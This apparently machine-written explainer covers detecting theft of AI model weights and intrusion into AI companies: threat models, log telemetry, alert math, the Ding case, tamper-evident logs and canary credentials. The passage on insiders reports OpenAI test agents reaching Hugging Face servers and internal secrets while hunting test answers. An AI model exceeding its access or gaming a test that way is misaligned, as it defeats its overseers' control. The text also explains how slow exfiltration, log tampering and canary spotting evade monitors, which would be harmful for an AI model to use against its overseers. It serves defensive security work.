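# Detecting theft of AI model weights and intrusion into unreleased AI systems

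## What can be stolen and who might try

Detection of AI model theft is the part of computer security that tries to find out whether someone has, without permission, copied, used or tampered with an AI company's models or entered the computers on which the company trains and tests them. The main asset is the *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. For the company, theft of the weights is a loss of property. Governments also have a stake, because a state that obtains a rival's weights could wipe out years of technological lead, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

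### Weights and checkpoints

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers until it has a score for every possible next piece of text. Before training, the weights are more or less random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The trained model's abilities depend on the final values of its weights.

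A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Training programs save checkpoints regularly so that they can resume after a hardware failure, which means a finished model leaves earlier versions behind. The files are large. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) also puts the leading models in the terabyte range.

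Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only hardware and the architecture (the plan of the model's layers), and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

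A company can make a stolen password useless by cancelling it, because the password only works on the company's own servers. A stolen checkpoint is as good as the original and can run on a machine with no connection to the owner, so the owner can't recall it, switch it off or count further copies. Encryption helps only if the thief gets the encrypted file without the key. The model's built-in restrictions don't last long after a theft either. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on protecting AI data centres, pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

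### Four kinds of loss

There are few public cases of copied weights. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. In both cases, the weights got out through people who had received them legitimately, so "leak" fits better than "theft". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025.

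In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists unfinished model weights among the data they reached, and *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists weights among the affected data. The weights belonged to a small number of customers. No one has reported that they included a frontier developer's flagship model.

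Someone can also use a model without permission and without taking its weights. The intruders at Fireworks mainly wanted to do this through *LLMjacking*, which means stealing the access tokens that let a program call a model, then reselling the access through underground gateways while the victim pays for the computing. 杨 reports that some companies have run up more than $100,000 in unexpected charges in a day this way. Another form of unauthorised use is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). Distillation is harder to classify than token theft because the person asking the questions may hold a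 valid, paid-up account.

Research know-how is a smaller target than model weights and in some ways harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the RAND study of weights, defines it as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It is held in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and someone can pass on a valuable piece of it in a short conversation. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. A stolen training method is useless without the computing power and staff to apply it, but it can improve every model that a well-equipped rival builds afterwards.

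The last thing an intruder can take is control of the training or test systems. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders got into Fireworks' development machines and ran their own job on them. RAND describes an earlier case in which attackers exploited flaws in Ray, a program that many AI companies use to spread work across machines, and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. An intruder with this control can spoil a training run or falsify a test result without copying anything, so a company that watches only for large outgoing files would miss it.

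### Where a checkpoint travels

RAND names five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation. The people and programs that can reach a checkpoint differ from one setting to the next.

The weights file begins on the training cluster, a large group of AI chips wired together in a data centre. The training program writes the file under a *service account*, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. The engineers who run the job and the cluster's administrators can usually read the file. Some of the cloud provider's staff can too, depending on how the company has set up rented machines. Outside code that the training program loads often runs with the program's permissions. Attackers once got a malicious package into a prerelease version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning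 library, and the package extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

The checkpoint then moves to bulk storage, where storage administrators, backup programs and anyone with the right access token can reach it. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because one token granted access to more files than intended. RAND also warns of forgotten copies, such as checkpoints left over from training or a researcher's "temporary" duplicate, which the security team cannot monitor because it doesn't know they exist. Write access is a risk as well as read access. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who uses write access to replace a checkpoint with an altered version.

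Evaluation gives more people and software access to the model. Researchers load the checkpoint to test it and train it further, testing software sends it thousands of tasks, and AI agents may run on it with tools and network access. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, and expected companies to end the practice.

To serve a model, the company loads its weights into the memory of the chips that run it. Customers send text and receive text back through an *API*, an interface for programs, which gives them no direct access to the weights file. Engineers who run the service and other software on the same hardware may have more direct access. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw in some graphics chips that let one program read data another had left in memory, possibly including weights.

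A *preview* is a model that the company offers to selected users before general release or in place of it. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it gives outside parties its most capable models through an API to keep control of the weights. The partner's employees and contractors then hold credentials that could be stolen, but the company can cancel them. If the partner instead runs the model on its own machines, the safety of the weights depends on the partner's security. In 2024, for example, an employee of an early-access customer leaked Mistral's model.

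### RAND's threat model

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and searched the record of past attacks, to find out how an attacker might get at weights. It listed 38 *attack vectors*, or routes an attacker can use to get closer to the weights. RAND included a route if it found a successful real-world use, if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret, or if most of those who commented thought the method was new but likely.

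The attack vectors fall into nine groups. Four concern ordinary digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, abusing credentials, undermining the system that grants access, and bypassing that system, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights. Another group is specific to AI and includes distillation and reconstructing weights from a model's answers. The others cover hard-to-reach networks and data, physical entry, suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. The attacks range from guessing a password to a military takeover of a data centre. RAND's main conclusion from this range is that strong defences against one group do not make up for weak defences against another.

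RAND then sorted attackers into five *operational capacity* classes, OC1 to OC5, by the effort they can put into a single operation (definitions reproduced in Brass-Gershovich et al.). Each class has a matching *security level*, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably withstand an OC3 attacker.

| Class and level | Upper bound on one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
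| OC2 / SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; stronger groups on low-priority attacks |
| OC3 / SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; also insiders | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 / SL4 | A hundred specialists, one year, $10 million, with state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
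| OC5 / SL5 | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion, with access built up over decades | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND does not assign its historical cases to classes, but some fit fairly well. Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four *zero-days* (software flaws still unknown to the maker) and reportedly involved attacks on five suppliers, which looks like OC5. Lapsus$ is harder to classify. It was a loose group that included teenagers, but it got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Okta, largely by deceiving people and hijacking phone numbers. An attacker's budget is a poor guide to what it will achieve against a company that has neglected basic security.

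The experts also scored how likely each class was to succeed with each vector, on a scale of 1 to 5, against an average technology company with SL1 protection. They rated eight vectors infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for one or both of the state classes. These scores are rounded expert opinion, and RAND reports that the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scores may also be too low, because most long-running, well-resourced intrusions go undiscovered for years and many never become public.

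Each level has a list of measures, including some for detection, starting with an access log at SL1. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. A year later, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. If that was right, most of them had not yet fully covered the threat from their own staff, which RAND leaves out of SL2 entirely.

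### Insiders and AI agents

An *insider* is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access someone else has taken over. RAND puts insiders in OC3 beside criminal syndicates because defending against either takes about the same effort. A disgruntled researcher has no budget and perhaps no hacking skill, but does have a working login. Insiders may act out of a grievance, for money or under blackmail, and some apply for the job intending to steal. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk but disagreed about the remedy. Some said that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

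Insiders are hard to detect because their logins are real and much of what they do is part of their job. An outsider who logs in with an employee's stolen password looks like that employee in the access records, at least at first.

AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks with software tools, are a new kind of insider because companies give them accounts, code and computing power. Thiergart argued in 2025 that security teams should treat them as insider threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a milder problem, in which a coding assistant with broad access shows restricted material to an employee who is not allowed to see it. In a more serious case, by the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had run code on 41 servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to International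 Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The agents were looking for the answers to a test, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found no malicious intent. Detection therefore has to rely on what an account does, since the motive may be absent or quite unlike a thief's.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists call the full sequence of an attacker's actions a *kill chain*. For weight theft, a useful breakdown is entry, the search for credentials, movement between systems, collection, and exfiltration (moving data out of the organisation).

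Attackers often get in through a system far from their target. Those who breached the password company LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. A company may notice a login from an unfamiliar device or a program behaving in a new way, but it may also notice nothing. An earlier RAND study found that a zero-day typically stays unknown to outsiders for about five years after someone first finds it.

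The first machine an intruder breaks into rarely has access to anything valuable, so the intruder looks for credentials that give access to other systems. At the Sands casino company, attackers entered through a poorly protected test server and extracted a senior systems engineer's login from it. This search leaves traces, such as a program reading stored passwords or an account retrieving secrets it has never needed.

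An intruder with better credentials moves on to other systems. In the breach of the US retailer Target, the attackers went from a heating and ventilation contractor into Target's network and then to the customer data. The sign of this movement is a connection that the account or machine has no reason to make, such as a contractor's billing account logging in to a payment system or an office laptop connecting to a storage server for checkpoints.

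Collection is the stage at which the intruder reads the files and perhaps gathers them in one place. Serving systems routinely read whole checkpoints, but a person's account rarely needs to, and neither does a program built to read test scores. The intruder must then transfer the data out. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and more than two weeks at a hundredth of that speed. The size of the weights therefore helps the defender, because a fast transfer causes a conspicuous burst of traffic and a slow one leaves a long time to notice it.

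Other kinds of theft offer fewer chances for detection. A person who resells a stolen access token needs only the first two stages and never moves the weights. An insider can begin at the collection stage. Someone stealing know-how might just remember it and send no data.

In the Fireworks breach, intruders used stolen internal credentials on 6 October 2026 to read secrets stored with a few customers' evaluation jobs. On 23 October an attack hit an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day the intruders used the provider to reach those machines. Fireworks detected this the same day. Although this *dwell time* (the time between an intruder's entry and discovery) was very short, the intruders could still have accessed customers' data.

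### Prevention, detection and response

*Prevention* blocks an unwanted action, such as a login or an attempt to open a file. *Detection* establishes that such an action is under way or has happened. *Response* is what the organisation does with that knowledge. Fireworks, for example, responded by cancelling credentials, isolating the affected systems, calling in investigators and telling its customers. Some measures serve more than one purpose. A cap on outgoing traffic may prevent the theft of a whole checkpoint, or else slow it down and give the people monitoring the system more time to notice.

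No response can undo the theft of a checkpoint, so an alert while an intruder is still searching for credentials is much more useful than one after exfiltration. A late discovery still helps somewhat, because the company can warn the authorities, close the route before it can be used to steal the next model, and plan on the assumption that someone else is running the stolen one.

### What "canary" means

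In computer security, a *canary* is something placed to give early warning, named after the canaries that miners once took underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people. It is a kind of *honeytoken*, a planted item with no legitimate use, such as a password that opens nothing and triggers an alert when anyone tries it. Honest employees have no reason to use the password, but an intruder searching for credentials may try it.

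Machine-learning researchers also use the word "canary" for markers that don't trigger an alert. Researchers who create benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, put a unique string of characters called a canary string in their files so that developers can filter out any document containing it before training. If a model can still reproduce the string, its training data probably included files from the benchmark, and its score on that test is suspect.

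The other use comes from privacy research. A tester plants an invented record in the training data, such as a sentence with a random nine-digit number, and checks after training whether the model assigns that number a higher probability than the other possible numbers. The usual measure, *exposure*, is log₂ of the number of candidates minus log₂ of the planted number's rank among them. If the planted number ranks first among a billion candidates, its exposure is about 30, a strong sign of memorisation, while a rank in the middle gives about 1. The tester learns what the model absorbed from its data, but neither a planted record nor a benchmark string alerts the owner if someone copies the model.

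## How access records are turned into alerts

Most detection begins with *telemetry*, the records that computers automatically keep of logins, file reads, network traffic and other activity. A large company's systems produce far more of it than anyone could read. According to The Wire China, Google's security staff testified at a trial in January 2026 that one logging system captured about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity. They also testified that software tracking uploads and downloads recorded 6 million events a day. Programs therefore search the records for signs of trouble and pass a small share to people as *alerts*.

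### Sources of telemetry

Six kinds of record matter most for model weights. One comes from the cloud *control plane*, the interface administrators use to create machines, change permissions and copy disks.

| Source | What one record contains | Theft it would show | Theft it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and logins | Account, time, device, network address, result of the second login check | Someone using a stolen password from a strange device | An insider at the usual desk |
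| Storage reads | Account, file, bytes returned, time | A person's account reading a whole checkpoint | A copy taken from a serving machine's memory, or from a forgotten duplicate |
| Decryption keys | Account, key, requesting service, time | An account unlocking a checkpoint it has never needed | Theft of weights that a program has already decrypted |
| Control-plane calls | Account, command, target, new settings | An intruder giving a new account access to storage | Reads that use existing permissions |
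| Host sensors | Program, the program that started it, user, files opened, connections made | A data-processing program that suddenly starts searching for passwords | Anything on a machine without a sensor |
| Network flows | Sending and receiving addresses, byte count, start and end times | A large transfer to an unknown address | A slow transfer, or one to a service that staff use every day |

Logs of storage reads are the most direct record of a theft, but a company may not have them. The large cloud providers generally leave logging of individual file reads off by default because the logs are large and cost money to keep.

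Encryption key logs provide a partial second record of file access. Storage systems commonly encrypt each file with its own key and lock that key with a master key held by a separate service. To read the file, a program must request that the service unlock the file's key, and the service logs the request. An intruder who has taken over the storage system may be unable to alter that log. But to save money, many systems unlock a key once and reuse it, so one log entry can correspond to thousands of reads.

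Host sensors help when login records look normal. Elastic, a security software company, points out in its guidance for AI companies that an intruder who makes a legitimate program run hostile code acts under that program's account. A host sensor can still record that a program built to convert datasets has started a command line. Elastic recommends pairing host records with control-plane logs, so that the host records show a program collecting credentials and the control-plane logs show someone using them.

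Routers and the gateways that staff use to connect from home usually can't run these sensors, and espionage groups exploit this gap. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes groups that establish themselves on such devices and read passwords from the passing traffic, so they may never need to touch an office computer.

### One checkpoint read, from log to decision

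Suppose that, starting at 2:14 on a Sunday morning, the account of a researcher who tests models reads all 400 pieces of an unreleased checkpoint. The storage service writes a record of each read. A collector program copies these records to a central store and converts them to the same format as records from other systems. A detection program then groups the 400 records into one event, which shows that the account read two terabytes in six minutes.

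The 400 records alone don't show whether this was a theft, so the detection program adds information from other systems. The researcher is on the evaluation team and logged in from the usual laptop. But the account has never read this checkpoint before, no scheduled test matches the read, and the machine that received the data was created within the last hour. A rule flags cases where a person's account has read most of an unreleased checkpoint outside a registered job, so the program puts an alert at the top of the queue.

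The analyst on duty first checks whether the new machine has sent anything out of the network. The analyst then phones the researcher, since a thief who controls the account could answer a chat message. The researcher may say that a test crashed and they had to rerun it by hand. If the records on the machine match that explanation, the analyst closes the alert and writes down why.

If nobody answers, the analyst has to act without knowing whether the activity is legitimate. Cutting the new machine's outside connections causes little disruption. Suspending the account is more drastic, because it may stop a legitimate overnight job and will alert a guilty insider that someone is watching. A checkpoint this large usually takes hours to transfer out of the network, so the analyst has time to decide if the alert arrived within minutes and someone is on duty on Sundays.

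### Fixed rules, learned baselines and language models

The rule in this example is a fixed condition that a person wrote in advance. Elastic sells hundreds of these rules, mostly specific ones. One flags an access token for Amazon's cloud when someone uses it from several addresses, and another flags a burst of requests for many different stored secrets. An analyst can see at once why a rule fired, and engineers can test it before they rely on it, but somebody has to foresee the behaviour it should detect. The simplest rules look for known bad addresses or files, and Kutscher warns that these are no longer enough on their own because attackers change their infrastructure so quickly.

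A *learned baseline* is a statistical description of what an account or machine normally does. The program flags large departures from it. The simplest version computes an account's average daily reading and the standard deviation (a measure of how much the amount varies from day to day), then scores each day by how many standard deviations it lies above the average. Suppose a researcher reads 50 gigabytes a day with a standard deviation of 20. Reading a two-terabyte checkpoint in one day gives a score of about 97, which is easy to detect. Spread over 122 days, the same theft adds 16 gigabytes a day and scores 0.8, which is within normal variation. The slow theft also raises the average, so the baseline gradually absorbs it. New employees have no baseline, so companies often compare them with colleagues in the same job.

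After rules and baselines have produced alerts, language models group the ones that seem to belong to a single attack and draft an explanation for the analyst. Hugging Face has said that this kind of triage first revealed its July 2026 intrusion. A model can connect a strange login on one machine with access to a secret on another, even if nobody wrote a rule for the combination. It can also write a fluent but wrong explanation, and attackers can plant instructions in some of the text it reads, such as file names and commands.

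There is little measured evidence of how well these methods work. Elastic publishes its rules without detection rates or false positive rates. It demonstrated its language-model triage by replaying the Hugging Face intrusion with mock data, which shows that the product can piece together a known attack, but not how often it would report a false one from routine alerts. Elastic also advertises that AI agents cut its own team's triage time from 30 minutes to under 3, but this measures speed, not accuracy. The closest measure of success is Kutscher's finding that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% the year before, though the figure isn't broken down by detection method.

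A few fixed rules seem the best place to start for weights, because a company can list nearly every legitimate reason to read a whole checkpoint. Baselines are more useful for research know-how, which has no comparable list of legitimate uses.

### The base-rate problem

All three methods can produce far more false alerts than true ones, because malicious events are so rare. Suppose a company's systems record 10 million events a day, 10 of them malicious. Its detector flags 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its *false positive rate*). It produces about 10 true alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones.

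Bayes' rule gives the chance that any one alert is real:

P(malicious | alert) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of events that are malicious (one in a million), d is the detection rate (0.99) and f is the false positive rate (0.001). With these values, just under one alert in a thousand is real. At half an hour per alert, the company would need 625 analysts working eight-hour days. At Elastic's figure of three minutes per alert, it would still need more than 60.

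Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds only one true alert every ten days. The false positive rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million, for half the alerts to be real.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what an intrusion detector can do. Axelsson assumed a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records, so that one record in 50,000 was malicious. For two-thirds of its alerts to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag at most one in 100,000 harmless records.

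A company can reduce false alerts by combining signals. Before any alert, the odds that an event is malicious are one to a million. By Bayes' rule, an alert from the detector above multiplies those odds by d/f, or 990, to about one to a thousand. An alert from a second detector of the same quality that looks at something unrelated multiplies them by 990 again, which makes them close to even. If the company only alerts people when both detectors fire, it gets about 10 true alerts and 10 false ones a day, which one analyst could handle.

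This calculation assumes that the two detectors' false alerts are unrelated. If the same harmless events tend to confuse both, so that the second detector fires on one in ten of the first's false alerts, the company gets 1,000 false alerts a day instead of 10. Requiring both detectors to fire also misses some real attacks. If each detector catches 70% of thefts and their misses are independent, both will fire on only 49% of thefts.

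A company can also reduce the number of events it has to judge. If people's accounts read checkpoints directly only 2,000 times a day, and a program handles all other reads, a false positive rate of 0.1% on those 2,000 reads means two false alerts a day. This is a reason to keep even trusted people from accessing the weights directly.

### Why ordinary research looks like theft

Signals in an AI company are rarely independent, because a busy researcher sets off several at once. Before a deadline, someone may work at 3 a.m. from a hotel, start dozens of new machines, and load every checkpoint from a training run to see when the model gained an ability. Compressing a model to run on cheaper chips means reading all its weights and writing a smaller copy somewhere else, which a thief preparing to transfer the model would also do. Security testers go further and deliberately search for secrets.

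AI agents add to the confusion because they install software, retry failed commands and open files at a rate that would be unusual for a person. Elastic advises companies to tolerate noisy activity, such as repeated software installs, on machines where it is normal, but to keep alerts on four outcomes even for an approved agent: a worker program starting a command line, the collection of credentials, the use of those credentials, and a connection from a new or AI-related program to an unusual destination.

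The most useful information is often outside the security system. If researchers register a job before it reads a checkpoint, a program can compare the read with the registration and automatically discard most harmless events. Filling in the registration form takes time and irritates researchers, and one who finds it too slow may keep a private copy of the weights to avoid it, which would be worse than having no form.

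### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer in Thiergart's example, took documents about chips and data centres, not model weights. But court records from his case show how a large company's monitoring performed against an actual insider.

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, and had legitimate access to confidential material as part of the job. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. By the trial, prosecutors had counted over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, including 105 alleged trade secrets.

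Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Google had a *data loss prevention* system, which inspects outgoing files for signs of confidential material. According to *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026), a Google security manager testified that cutting and pasting had removed the information that identified Google as the author. The filter was a fixed rule that depended on such labels, including authors' identifiers and the folder a document came from, and Ding had moved the text into new files.

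A learned baseline might not have detected the copying much better, because Ding had taken copious notes since the first day at Google and note-taking was normal for that account. On 21 May 2022, Ding converted 129 notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which is a more promising signal.

Google's monitoring did not raise an alert until December 2023, when Ding uploaded another 66 files. Some contained information about Google employees, and The Wire China reports that Google worried Ding might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, held a video call with Ding on 8 December. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that all copies were gone, and Fuller closed the case. Google's logs already contained records of the earlier uploads, but nobody at Google found them until three weeks later.

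Ding was in China during that call, trying to raise money for a start-up. The indictment describes Google's "Impossible Location Signal", which notifies the security team when an employee's badge opens a door in one place while the account logs in from another. At Ding's request, a colleague scanned his badge at the California office on 4, 6 and 8 December. That should have produced the mismatch the signal was built to detect, but Google failed to flag it, according to The Wire China.

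In late December Google learned from an outside tip that Ding had presented the start-up to investors in Beijing. It suspended his account about an hour later, then searched the old logs and found the uploads. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to take a one-way flight to Beijing.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, called this "a big failure on the part of Google security". That is fair about December, when Google had a suspect and did not look back through the records, but a little harsh about 2022. With six million uploads and downloads a day, even a filter that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand would have produced 6,000 false alerts a day, making Ding's files hard to find.

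A jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts in January 2026, and the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew the conduct would benefit China's government, but upheld the seven counts of trade-secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding was sentenced to a year in prison minus one day (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*) and is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone.

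### How long intruders stay, and how long logs last

Google found out about Ding's first upload 587 days after it happened. Most discoveries are much quicker. Kutscher reports a median dwell time of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and are insiders from their first day. These two figures are more relevant to an AI company. In 122 days, a thief could move two terabytes at about 1.5 megabits per second, less than a video call often uses.

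The real figures for skilled spies are probably worse, since Mandiant can only count intrusions that someone has discovered.

Old logs are valuable when intruders stay in a network for a long time. Kutscher describes intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM and stayed for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90. Such a company can discover the intruders without knowing how they got in or what left the network in the first ten months. If Google had kept only 90 days of records, its search in December 2023 would have missed every upload from 2022 and spring 2023.

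Old logs are only useful if the intruder has not edited them. Someone with administrator rights on a machine can delete entries, switch off logging before reading a file, or change the clock so that events appear in the wrong order. The usual defense is for each machine to send its records immediately to *append-only storage*, a separate system that accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a fixed date. Different administrators should run that system, or one stolen login could give an intruder access to both the machine and the stored logs.

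A *hash chain* makes tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. The log system computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If an intruder changes entry 500, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An intruder who controls the entire log could recompute the whole chain of fingerprints, so the company regularly copies the latest one to a place the intruder can't reach. If anyone then alters an entry made before that copy, an auditor who recomputes the chain will get a fingerprint that doesn't match the copy.

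None of this helps if the machine never sent a record, or if the record was false from the beginning. A hash chain would not have exposed Ding's badge scans, because the door reader correctly recorded that someone had used the badge. Missing records are easier to deal with. A machine that normally sends hundreds of entries a minute should trigger its own alert when it stops, and a company can compare two logs that should agree. If the key service unlocked a checkpoint but the storage log shows no read, something is wrong with one of the logs.

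### What monitoring costs staff

Google collected the times and places of badge scans, the network addresses of logins, and records of file transfers. Programs and analysts regularly searched this data for threats. Nearly all of it concerned people who had done nothing wrong. Work laptops also hold material that has little to do with work. Ding kept notes summarizing a self-help book and resolutions about communicating better with colleagues in the same application as the chip documents.

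False alerts also burden the employees they flag. Ten thousand a day in a company of 5,000 would average two per employee, but some employees would get more than others. According to the indictment, Google automatically limited network access for staff travelling to certain countries, including China and Iran. There is a sound security reason for this, but it most affects employees with family in those countries. The US government ended its China Initiative in 2022 after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, which rights groups had criticised. A security team that treats origin as a signal could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale. Staff who gather documents to report a safety problem to a regulator could also be flagged, because their activity can look just like stealing for a competitor.

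Companies can better protect employees' privacy without giving up detection. They can hide names in alerts until an analyst has a reason to see them, require a second person's approval before anyone opens an employee's files, and log the investigators' own searches. The hardest decision is how long to keep logs, because a longer history helps detect patient intruders but also records more of employees' working lives. A sensible compromise is to keep records of access to weights for years and delete detailed laptop records much sooner. Under that policy, however, Google could have lost the evidence against Ding, most of which came from laptop and upload records.

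## Honeytokens and canary credentials

The detectors in the previous section monitor real accounts and files, where nearly all activity is harmless. Honeytokens are decoys that honest staff have no reason to touch, so harmless activity rarely triggers an alert. A *canary credential* is a honeytoken that looks like a working password, key or access token. Canary credentials are especially useful for protecting model weights because most intruders must find and use several credentials before reaching a checkpoint.

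### From decoy files to honeywords

In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, traced a 75-cent accounting error to an intruder who was using the laboratory to reach military machines. The intruder never stayed connected long enough for engineers to trace the phone call. Early the next year, Stoll filled an account with invented documents about a missile-defence network. The intruder stayed connected to copy them, which gave the engineers time to trace the call to Hanover in West Germany. One document invited readers to write in for more material. A few months later, someone in Pittsburgh sent a letter requesting it, which showed that the intruder had passed the file on.

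Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word "honeytoken" in 2003, and Lance Spitzner, who studied attackers by letting them break into decoy computers called *honeypots*, made it popular. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) credits Spitzner with introducing the general approach. One of his examples was a fake hospital record for a patient named John F. Kennedy. The hospital has no such patient, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping.

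In 2013 the cryptographers Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest applied the idea to stolen password files. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who takes the file can often recover them by guessing. Juels and Rivest proposed storing each user's real password among, say, 19 false ones, which they called *honeywords*. A separate server holds only the position of the real password. A thief who recovers all 20 and picks one at random has a 95% chance of choosing a honeyword, and logging in with it sets off an alarm. Like all honeytokens, honeywords only work if they look as plausible as the real thing.

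### One canary key, from creation to alert

Canary keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, show how this works. An AWS access key consists of an ID, which a program sends openly with each request, and a secret, which it uses to sign the request.

The security team creates a new AWS user solely as a decoy and generates an access key for it. The key has to be real, because AWS would reject an invented one without recording the attempt anywhere the company could see. The team gives the user no permissions, or attaches a policy that denies every action, so a thief can't use the key to access anything.

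Next, the team enters the key's ID in a register, along with the file and machine where it will go, the date, and the person to alert. Each key should go in only one place. If the team put the same key on 50 machines, an alert would show that someone had broken in but not where.

The team then plants the key. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests putting it in a file named "credentials.legacy" in the same folder as the real credentials file, or in an extra profile called "backup" inside the real file. Ordinary programs use the default profile and ignore the others.

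If an intruder breaks into the machine and copies the file, this kind of canary raises no alert until someone uses the key. An intruder who waits a month before trying it stays hidden for that month.

When the thief tries the key, they often start with a harmless request to find out which user it belongs to. AWS answers this even if the user has no permissions, so the key appears to work. The thief then tries something more valuable, such as listing stored files, and AWS refuses. AWS logs both requests. The canary service reads the log, finds the key's ID in the register and sends the alert. According to Zeltser, this takes 2 to 30 minutes with the free service run by the security company Thinkst. *Honeypots for AI Agents* describes a faster tool, Snare, which sends an alert when a program tries to load the credential, before the program contacts AWS.

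The canary key's ID shows which file the intruder has read. The log adds the time of use, the network address, the software that sent the request and the commands it tried. The address may only lead to a rented machine, and the logged time is when the intruder used the key, not when they copied it. But if the team replaces the key every week, the ID also shows which week the intruder copied it.

A careful thief may recognise that a key is a canary. An AWS key's ID encodes the number of the account that issued it, so a thief with a list of the accounts behind popular canary services can discard those services' keys without trying them. Zeltser notes that researchers have catalogued such identifying details for Thinkst's hosted tokens, and tl;dr sec's *AI-powered Honeypots, GitHub Action Canaries, Microsoft’s Agentic Security Scanner* lists two free tools that spot canaries in files. A company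 can avoid this by creating canaries in its own accounts and giving them names that match its real credentials. Canaries also need to be replaced regularly, because AI can quickly pick out a decoy that nobody has accessed for six months, warns Tracebit, which sells canaries.

### Ten seconds from theft to use

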